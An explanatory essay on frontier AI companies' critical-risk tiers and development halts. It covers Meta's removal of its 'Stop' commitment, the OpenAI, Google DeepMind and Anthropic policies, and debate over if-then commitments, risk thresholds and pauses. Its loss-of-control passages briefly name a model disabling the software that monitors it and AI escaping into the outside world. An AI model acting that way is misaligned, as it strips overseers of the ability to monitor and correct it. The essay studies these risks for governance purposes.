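# Critical-risk tiers and development halts as a release policy for frontier AI companies

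## What Meta promised in 2025 and changed in 2026

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system, today usually built around a large language model, that is at least as capable as the most advanced existing systems. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The abilities that help a biologist or a network engineer may also help someone produce a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. Most leading developers therefore publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test their most capable models for catastrophic risk and what they do with the results.

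Frameworks commonly sort models into tiers of rising risk. The highest tier, often called "critical", carries the heaviest consequence, which in some frameworks is a development halt, where the company stops training or further building the model. A halt is stricter than a release hold, where the company keeps the model from outside users but may continue to work on it.

In February 2025, Meta made an unusually plain promise to stop developing any model that reached its critical tier and whose risk it could not mitigate. In April 2026, it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Whether a promise like the original can work depends on how a company places a model in the tier, who decides that the risk cannot be mitigated, what exactly stops, who can check, and whether the company keeps its promise while competitors continue development. The texts leave more of this unclear than their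 headline terms suggest.

### The Seoul commitments

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, that was when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the idea. The Forum describes the shared design as "if-then": if a model shows a given ability, the company takes measures it chose in advance. This way, the company avoids paying for safeguards against dangers that don't yet exist, but has them ready when the dangers arrive.

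A company using this design first asks whether the model has an ability, such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology, that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If so, it adds mitigations such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access, then asks whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. Each question needs a threshold, meaning a test result or judgement that moves the model from one category to another. The Forum concedes that these judgements are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where analysts can draw on historical rates of component failure. When developers do attach numbers to the risk, they often get them by consulting experts.

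A diplomatic agreement brought the practice of a few companies closer to an industry norm. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. They included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. By the Frontier Model Forum's count, more than a dozen developers went on to publish one.

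The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under paragraph IV of the commitments, a company will develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds. At the end of that paragraph, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government repeated this promise in almost the same words in its press release on the summit.

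The promise is broad because it covers development, which happens out of public view, as well as release. But it is easy to satisfy, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other "trusted actors", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. The commitments have no enforcement clause. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they told the public and gave their reasons, a condition that became relevant to Meta two years later.

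### The framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit opened, and explicitly tied it to the Seoul commitments. Several other developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, but Meta started with catastrophic outcomes in two fields, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, meaning ways someone could use a model to cause it. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish and holds it to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. In another, a small group of people with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work.

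Meta listed an outcome only if it met four tests. Meta had to be able to simulate a plausible causal route to it, and the harm had to be devastating in scale, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model's tier then depended on how much it would increase someone's chances of carrying out a scenario.

The moderate tier covered models that would give no significant uplift towards any threat scenario. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. To measure it, researchers can give one group the model and a control group only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, then compare the results. Meta's policy was to release moderate-tier models with security and mitigations suited to the form of release. That could mean publishing the weights, the numerical parameters of a trained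 model, for anyone to download. A company cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so a mistake at this tier would have been hard to undo.

A model in the high tier would give significant uplift but would not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta's instruction for this tier was "Do not release". Only a core research team would have access, with protections against hacking and theft, while Meta added mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. Moderate-risk models could be released, so "Do not release" presumably meant holding a model back only until the mitigations had worked. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that evaluation science could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift, so the line between moderate and high depended on expert deliberation and senior managers' approval.

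The critical tier was for a model that would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it, and whose risk Meta could not mitigate in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing such a model and limit access to a small number of experts. It would also protect the model against hacking and theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it did not attach to the high tier.

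Meta defined this tier in two slightly different ways. In its table of tiers, a model is critical only if it would uniquely enable a scenario and the risk cannot be mitigated. In the accompanying text, uniquely enabling a scenario is enough to make a model critical, but work stops only if the risk also cannot be mitigated. An indefinite halt therefore requires both conditions under either definition.

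A temporary pause needs less. Meta promised to pause development once a model merely appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, before anyone had established that a catastrophe was within reach. It then set out four steps:

- **(a)** Meta puts mitigations in place to reduce the risk to moderate, as far as it can.
- **(b)** It runs a threat-modelling exercise, a structured search by experts for the routes from model to catastrophe, to learn whether other barriers still stand in the way.
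- **(c)** If it finds such barriers, it adds them to the framework as new threat scenarios, re-runs its assessments and assigns the model to whichever tier now fits.
- **(d)** If it finds none, it goes on looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

The promise was weakest at step (c). Suppose that a model could enable a well-resourced group to produce a dangerous biological agent, which is one of Meta's scenarios, and that in step (b) Meta then found a later stage of the attack that the model did little to help with. Meta would add that stage to the framework as a new scenario. Because the model did not enable the new scenario, it could, in wording from elsewhere in the document, "move to the High threshold in the new iteration of the Framework". Meta would then no longer be obliged to stop development.

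The step is defensible, because a threat scenario covers only an essential part of what leads to a catastrophe, and a model that overcomes one obstacle may not overcome the next. Without some means of correction, a badly drawn scenario could also stop a harmless project. But Meta gave itself the power to change the test after seeing the result, as often as it chose and without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Reclassifying a model would have ended the development halt but not the release hold, since high-tier models were not for release either.

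A smaller problem is that a stop to development, taken literally, would rule out the repairs in step (a) and the fresh assessments in step (c). Meta defined development as training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and evaluating a model before release, and it also listed fine-tuning among its mitigations. Meta must have meant a stop to work that makes the model more capable, but it did not say how to distinguish that work from repairs.

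### Version 2

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the renamed second version of the policy. The table shows its tiers next to the earlier ones.

| Tier | Meta, 3 February 2025 | Meta, 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: condition | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |
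| Critical: security | Access for a small number of experts; protection against hacking and theft as far as feasible and commercially practicable | Heightened access controls on the weights, with the same qualification |
| Critical: action | "Stop development": pause, then the four steps | "Develop with Mitigations": deploy only after validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower; develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
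| High: condition | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| High: security | Access for a core research team; protection against hacking and theft | Heightened access controls on the weights; protection against tampering and theft |
| High: action | "Do not release": mitigate the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", after validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
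| Moderate: condition | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Relevant capabilities, but no substantial contribution to any threat scenario ("moderate or lower") |
| Moderate: security | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on the deployment strategy |
| Moderate: action | "Release" | "Deploy" |

In the change log at the end of the document, Meta records that it changed the measure for the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the measure for the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It adds that all tiers now permit the company to proceed with sufficient mitigations. Near the front of the 2025 document, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In 2026 Meta kept the condition and the reference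 to the table but deleted the words about stopping development. It also removed the table's four-step procedure, including the automatic pause while Meta investigates and the route in step (c) by which a critical model could move down a tier. Meta still reserves a general right to add or remove threat scenarios as its understanding improves.

Other changes make the policy stricter. Meta's main causal standard is now "substantially contribute", which requires the model to be only a material factor in the outcome, whereas "uniquely enable" requires it to be an essential controlling factor. More models should meet this standard and so fall into the upper tiers. Meta also made one of its cyber scenarios easier to meet. The scenario used to require breaking into a network with state-of-the-art protection, and now requires breaking into one with security typical of its kind.

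Meta also changed its definition of a frontier model. According to the change log, the old definition covered models that exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, that would have exempted the models of a developer slightly behind its rivals. A model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Any model Meta trained with at least 10^26 computing operations also qualifies.

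The largest addition is a third field, loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or switch off an AI system and have no feasible way of regaining control. Meta tracks the failure of two safeguards, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation, instead of listing the disasters they are meant to prevent. In one scenario, AI research accelerates until new behaviours appear faster than the company can test for them. In another, a model disables the software that monitors it.

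This addition is relevant to the halt because withholding a model from release offers little protection against a danger that arises inside the company. Meta notes that loss of control may be about as likely in internal deployment, where only the company's own staff and systems use the model, as in any other kind. That may be why the 2026 critical tier has a condition the 2025 one lacked, under which continued development is itself the source of risk. In the 2026 document, Meta recognised more clearly than before that building a model could be dangerous, but it also withdrew its plainest promise to stop development.

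### What is left of the halt

Version 2 still contains a conditional halt but states the condition in two inconsistent ways. In the table, Meta will proceed with development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it does not define an acceptable level for a model under development. The text below the table is much more demanding, allowing Meta to continue only when it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the moderate tier or lower. On paper this is stricter than the 2025 rule, since step (d) would have let work resume once Meta had merely identified adequate mitigations.

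In the same passage, Meta says that the security a critical model needs, including tight limits on who can access its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires a wider team to work with the model. If Meta applied that security in full, it would have to stop most work on the model until the safeguards were ready, whatever the tier was called.

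How far Meta is still committed to a halt therefore depends on which passage governs. The detailed text requires a pause until Meta has validated its safeguards, but the table, which Meta refers to in its statement of scope, allows it to continue at a level of risk that Meta alone judges acceptable. The security argument does not remove the ambiguity, because the table requires protection only as far as is commercially practicable, and a company in a hurry might decide that locking out its own engineers is not practicable. The detailed text is better evidence of what Meta intended because it is more specific, but an outsider could not confidently hold Meta to it.

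Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the 8 April announcement that accompanied its Muse Spark model, called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair in several respects. Besides widening the scope and loosening the causal standard, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, covering its test results, mitigations and reasons for deploying, and it named the executives who make the decisions. The announcement does not mention that Meta had removed "Stop". The change log records the removal but gives no reason for it, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly and Meta undertakes in version 2 to justify its modifications in the change log. Meta has also promised to reassess the framework at least every twelve months, so the next review is due by April 2027.

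### The top tier at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its 15 April version, has a critical tier for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The tier is reserved for abilities that carry a real risk of opening a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In all three fields, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. This is as blunt as Meta's old "Stop", but the stated condition for lifting the halt is that OpenAI has specified the safeguards. A separate requirement, that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, governs the work that follows. Google DeepMind (2025)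 builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, which it reserves for the threats that call for its most rigorous governance and mitigation. The Frontier Model Forum classes these levels with the thresholds that mark a dangerous ability in a model without added safeguards. Reaching one is therefore closer to the start of Google DeepMind's inquiry, which ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable, than to a finding that safeguards have failed. "Critical" thus means something different at Google DeepMind than it did in Meta's 2025 table, where a model earned the label only if mitigation had already proved impossible.

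Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April 2026, when version 3.1 added a category called Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the critical level. In May 2026 it published a companion, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fitted new laws in California and the European Union. The new document says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

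OpenAI then reached the critical level before it had rewritten its framework. In August it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, having rated earlier models no higher than high. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would extend the framework across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that most of it dated from 2023. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first critical model, still under the existing framework. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

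OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, gives the fullest account of what has developed since. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches outside users. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The post describes a working practice, but no rewritten Preparedness Framework had been found by early December 2026. The tier definitions of April 2025 therefore remain the latest known, even though a model has already met one of them.

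OpenAI's leaders have meanwhile begun to argue for thresholds that no single company would set. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

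## The argument for tying a halt to a threshold

Meta's old "Stop" and OpenAI's "halt further development" share a design. The company names in advance the evidence that would make it stop, and it keeps building until that evidence appears. For such a rule to prevent a catastrophe at a price worth paying, six premises have to hold:

1. Tests reveal a dangerous capability before it does harm.
2. Someone judges correctly when mitigations fall short.
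3. A halt stops the activity that causes the harm.
4. The company obeys its own rule.
5. One company's halt lowers the total risk.
6. Unneeded halts cost less than the harm avoided.

The first five must all hold for a halt to prevent the harm. A company could test well, judge honestly and stop training, and still fail to prevent it if a competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later. The sixth concerns the rule's downsides, since even a rule that worked perfectly might stop too many harmless projects.

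### The if-then case

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the if-then design, explained it for general readers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, a company delays deployment or development until its mitigations are ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The model meets the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If it cannot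 meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. He notes that this probably means pausing development at the first signs that a model is approaching the threshold.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it. He said they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. Under his plan, companies would stop scaling up their models at set levels of capability and resume only when they met set safety targets. Governments would then base laws on the voluntary system.

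Hubinger's plan depends on distinguishing capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which measure whether it would try. He thought careful engineers could run capability evaluations reliably, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations robustly. For the most dangerous models, a company would therefore have a usable test for starting a halt but none for ending it. Hubinger accepted this. A company stuck at the threshold would have to move resources into interpretability, the study of how models work internally, until it could show its model was safe.

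A conditional rule can appeal to people who disagree about present danger. Karnofsky expected it to attract those who think dangerous models are imminent, because they would get important mitigations soon. Those who think such models are distant or impossible would give up little beyond the cost of running tests. Siméon Campos, a critic who posts online as simeon c, replied to an earlier version of this claim that the compromise was only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. Karnofsky had himself written that the world would pause now if it were up to him. The bargain does favor the more optimistic side, because people who think the danger has already arrived get a promise about the future while the development they object to continues.

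The rule also gives a company a reason to build mitigations early. This works even if no halt ever happens, as long as the company believes one could. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a few years can work out when it will need stronger security and filters, and hire accordingly. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. He hoped for a "race to the top", with companies competing on safeguards because they could not release powerful models without them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was helping to refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies made protective measures more urgent, and made a pause more likely if those measures came too late.

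Finally, a company that commits to the halt gives up nothing until a model meets the threshold. Hubinger observed that companies and governments are much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than value they already have. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can also agree to the halt, because a threshold that no model reaches restricts nobody. But by the time the halt applies, the future value the company agreed to risk has become a valuable model it already has, so Hubinger's observation also implies that the promise will be harder to keep than to make.

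In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the system would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Meanwhile, he suggested, companies could include a clause allowing them to abandon the commitment if a developer that had not made it was close to building more capable models. Christiano also said that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

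### How the links combine

Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain of plausible premises weakens. They are not estimates of any real policy.

Take a model that would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened. Suppose that tests have a 0.8 chance of revealing the danger in time. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that someone correctly judges the mitigations inadequate. If both of these hold, there is a 0.8 chance that a halt would cover the harmful activity, then a 0.7 chance that the company obeys its rule, and then a 0.5 chance that its halt lowers the total risk enough to avert the harm. Because each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain holds:

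0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.1344

The policy prevents the harm in about 13% of cases, even though each link has at least a 50% chance of holding. The table shows how that figure would change if one link became certain and the others stayed the same.

| Link made certain | Assumed probability | Harm averted | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the capability in time | 0.8 | 16.8% | 3.4 |
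| Someone judges the mitigations correctly | 0.6 | 22.4% | 9.0 |
| The halt stops the harmful activity | 0.8 | 16.8% | 3.4 |
| The company obeys | 0.7 | 19.2% | 5.8 |
| The halt lowers the total risk | 0.5 | 26.9% | 13.4 |

Strengthening the weakest link would improve the policy most. On these numbers, solving the problem of rivals would double the policy's effect, while perfect tests would add only 3.4 percentage points. Even if the problem of rivals were solved and judgement were perfect, the policy would avert the harm in only about 45% of cases. To avert it in half of cases, five equally strong links would each have to hold about 87% of the time.

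In practice, the links affect one another. The more a company would lose from a halt, the more it wants to find that its model has not met the threshold, so a stricter rule could lead to worse judgements. The calculation also assumes that a halt that fails to lower the total risk has no effect, but it could do harm if it gave a more reckless developer the lead. On the other hand, the 13% includes only the harm that halts avert. It leaves out any benefit from companies building good mitigations early because of the threat of a halt.

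### The objection from risk management

Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compares RSPs with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Campos had been working on AI standards and studying safety rules in dangerous industries, particularly nuclear power. In conventional risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then searches systematically for risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and reduces them until they are within the limit. Campos thought capability tests were useful for monitoring risks that a company had already identified and assessed, but he thought AI companies were using them as a substitute for that assessment.

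Campos's first complaint was that the policies did not give probabilities of harm. Anthropic, for example, had called it "unlikely" that a model at one of its safety levels could survive by itself in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If it then happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. He raised a similar problem with a proposed threshold for biological weapons, under which a model would be too dangerous if it made most people with a life-sciences degree as effective as specialists with doctorates. Without a stated limit on the harm, there is no way to decide whether a model that did this for only 10% of them would be acceptable.

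Campos also objected that companies had no systematic way of finding dangers they had not thought of, such as those that arise when several capabilities interact. He cited Chernobyl, where engineers had not believed the accident was possible. His last main objection was to the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is more responsible than its rivals. He argued that since every company thinks this of itself, the clause "is effectively killing commitments".

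These are serious criticisms of how companies judge risk and whether they keep their word, but conventional risk management would not necessarily produce a halt either. The passages of ISO 31000 that Campos quotes allow an organisation to avoid a risk by stopping the activity, retain the risk "by informed decision", or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. Campos acknowledged that risk specialists in other industries consider the standard and its AI-specific version extremely weak. A company following these standards would have to be clearer about the risk it was taking, but it could still decide to take it.

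Supporters mostly replied that the policies would improve with use. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argued that releasing policies early and revising them might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. A defender commenting on Campos's essay agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but wrote that the real disagreement was over whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier to pass later. The defender expected many more opportunities to legislate as AI became more important to the economy, whereas Campos feared there would be too little time. Campos also asked for evidence that any industry had raised weak initial standards in this way within five years. Meta's revision after fourteen months is inconclusive evidence, since it covered more dangers but removed the promise to stop.

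### Thresholds stated as probabilities of harm

A threshold could include the probabilities that Campos says are missing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. For instance, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

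Other industries already use limits of this kind. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries that use two limits like these commonly require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

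Risk thresholds have several advantages over capability thresholds. They address harm directly, whereas a capability that looks dangerous may do little damage if few people want to misuse it or society is well defended. They also let a company compare cyber and biological risks in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly. And because the company sets the limit before it sees the results, it has less room to decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable.

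The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are no failure records like those nuclear engineers have, and researchers understand little about why models fail. Knowledge is also divided between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know most about potential attackers. A company could exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Even industries with much better data disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

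They therefore recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A company, or preferably a regulator, would set a limit on harm. Analysts would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and estimate roughly where the risk would exceed the limit. The company would use this analysis to help set its capability thresholds. When deciding what to do, it would rely mainly on those thresholds and also consider direct estimates of risk.

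The proposal would therefore repair the if-then approach more than replace it. It would give a company a reason for choosing one threshold over another, and outsiders could dispute that reason, but it would not make the company abide by the threshold.

Someone would also have to decide what to measure the risk against. The Frontier Model Forum says a company can use a fixed historical baseline or count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. The first option may put the company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and the second may allow total risk to rise gradually ("risk creep"). Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company also includes the models it expects from competitors in its baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

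### What a halt has to be worth

Putting a probability on harm also makes it possible to compare the harm with the cost of a halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delay costs $5 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, and reduces the chance of a $2 trillion loss by half a percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.005 × $2 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the cost of the delay. A loss of that size is plausible for a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic had reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, about seven times as much.

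Too many false alarms would eliminate the margin. If one halt involved a harmless model and the company needed a second to obtain the same half-point reduction, the cost would rise to $10 billion and the policy would only break even. With three halts, the policy would lose $5 billion.

If the policy averts the harm in only 13.4% of cases, it reduces the risk by half a percentage point only if the model would otherwise have had about a 3.7% chance of causing the loss. For a model with a 1% chance, the same policy would be worth about $2.7 billion, less than the cost of the delay. A halt can therefore cost more than it is worth even when the danger is real, if the rest of the policy does not work well enough.

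Deciding how cautious to be is partly a moral choice. Koessler and colleagues explain that decision-makers will accept more risk if they worry more about losing benefits than about missing dangers. The benefits are also hard to price. Maritime regulators have estimated the benefits of an activity from company revenues, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. The costs and benefits of a halt also fall on different people. In the example, the company bears much of the $5 billion cost, while most of the $10 billion benefit goes to people outside it, so a halt that is good for society may still be bad for the company.

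### A pause that waits for no threshold

Some people would halt development without waiting for a test result, because they think the risk is already too high or that tests cannot show that it is low enough. Karnofsky concedes part of this in his Carnegie Endowment primer. He writes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who believe the risks are huge and imminent.

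The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that supporters of the if-then approach should, by their own reasoning, want companies to pause now. It suggests that if people had set thresholds in 2020, one of them would have been apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It says that models have since met, or nearly met, every threshold on its list, and that nobody knows what mitigations would be appropriate.

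An obvious weakness of the argument is that whoever writes the list today already knows which thresholds models have crossed. People in 2020 might also have picked behaviour that sounded alarming but did not lead to serious harm. Still, the problem with thresholds is real. Something that seems intolerable in advance can come to seem normal when it arrives gradually, and a company that can revise its own policy can then move the threshold.

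Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it was unrealistic because it would require companies and governments to give up too much present value and would not be clearly tied to a demonstrated risk. He thought that if a full stop ever happened, it would probably be through an RSP with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

An immediate pause avoids two of the weak links, because nobody has to detect a dangerous capability or judge whether mitigations are adequate. Leaving those links out of the invented example raises the share of harm averted from 13% to 28%. But the higher figure assumes companies would be just as likely to obey a pause that cost them money from the first day, and that the pause would lower total risk just as often. A pause by one company would have the same problem with rivals as a threshold-based halt. It would also be certain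 to cost money, and it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. The case for an immediate pause is therefore much stronger if governments impose it on every developer, and if the chance of catastrophe is already high.

### Second thoughts in 2025 and 2026

The difference between voluntary and legally binding policies has become central to the debate. In a review posted below Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025, a commenter wrote that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs enforced through international regulation might roughly be. The commenter noted that even Anthropic had not yet defined the requirements for its next safety level, and doubted that governments would enforce such policies soon. Hubinger replied that government action was the second step of his plan. The commenter agreed but thought the essay's title promised too much.

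A larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, a revision led by Karnofsky, and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not implement adequate mitigations. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could let less responsible developers take the lead. It also said that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive mitigations or a pause. If that is right, the halt rule was biasing the judgement it depended on. Anthropic had an interest in giving up the commitment, so its account is not neutral evidence, but any company with a similar rule would have the same incentive.

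In 2023, Campos asked companies to separate what they would do voluntarily from what they thought would be sufficient to manage the risk, and to say that regulation should require the latter. Anthropic did this in Version 3.0, which lists the company's own commitments separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that they still rely largely on the company's own assessment.

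Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the work of Koessler and colleagues. They were initially critical of the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

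Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have led others to act. A report that found the risk unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They add that if the main obstacle is that stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation than it has so far.

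## What puts a model in the critical tier

A test can trigger a halt only for a danger that someone has thought of and found a way to measure. Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios it has identified, lists the capabilities a model would need in each scenario, and then chooses tests for those capabilities.

In one scenario, a small, low-skilled group becomes able to do complex chemical or biological work. According to Meta's 2026 framework, a model would need doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to explain technical material to people without training in order to help such a group. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes how the company tested its Muse Spark model for these capabilities. The tests included questions about dangerous biology, laboratory protocols with errors to find, and practical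 virology problems. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the biology questions. Human experts score about 60% on part of the wider test from which those questions were taken, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers a later version of the model.

These written tests may overstate the danger, because a novice using a high-scoring model may still be unable to do the lab work. They may also miss dangers that depend on abilities Meta has not listed. Outsiders can't easily check the list, because Meta is withholding the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security.

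### Harms that do not count

Meta's four criteria for listing an outcome (plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable") exclude many serious harms. The framework leaves out any outcome nobody has imagined, because Meta must be able to simulate a plausible route to it. Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario, one of the limitations Campos criticized in such policies.

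The last criterion excludes harms that arrive slowly and that society could at least partly repair, however large they become. Mass unemployment spread over a decade or a gradual loss of trust in news and elections would probably not meet it. Meta says such harms are still serious but leaves them to its other safety processes. "Net new" excludes anything that the same kind of attacker can already do on the same scale and at the same cost. A state with a working nerve-agent programme would gain nothing new from a model that explained how to make nerve agents.

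Meta also leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its framework because the main obstacle is getting the materials, and it leaves out physical attacks by drone swarms because the tests are too immature. Loss of control could also happen slowly, if staff rely on AI systems until they no longer have the skill to supervise them. Meta lists this only as an emerging risk, so evidence of it could not currently put a model in the critical tier.

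Meta does not apply its criteria very strictly to the outcomes it includes. It includes large-scale fraud, although the losses build up over time and victims sometimes recover their money. For loss of control, Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow if its safeguards failed. Both decisions are cautious, but they show that the criteria leave plenty of room for judgement.

### An essential factor or a material one

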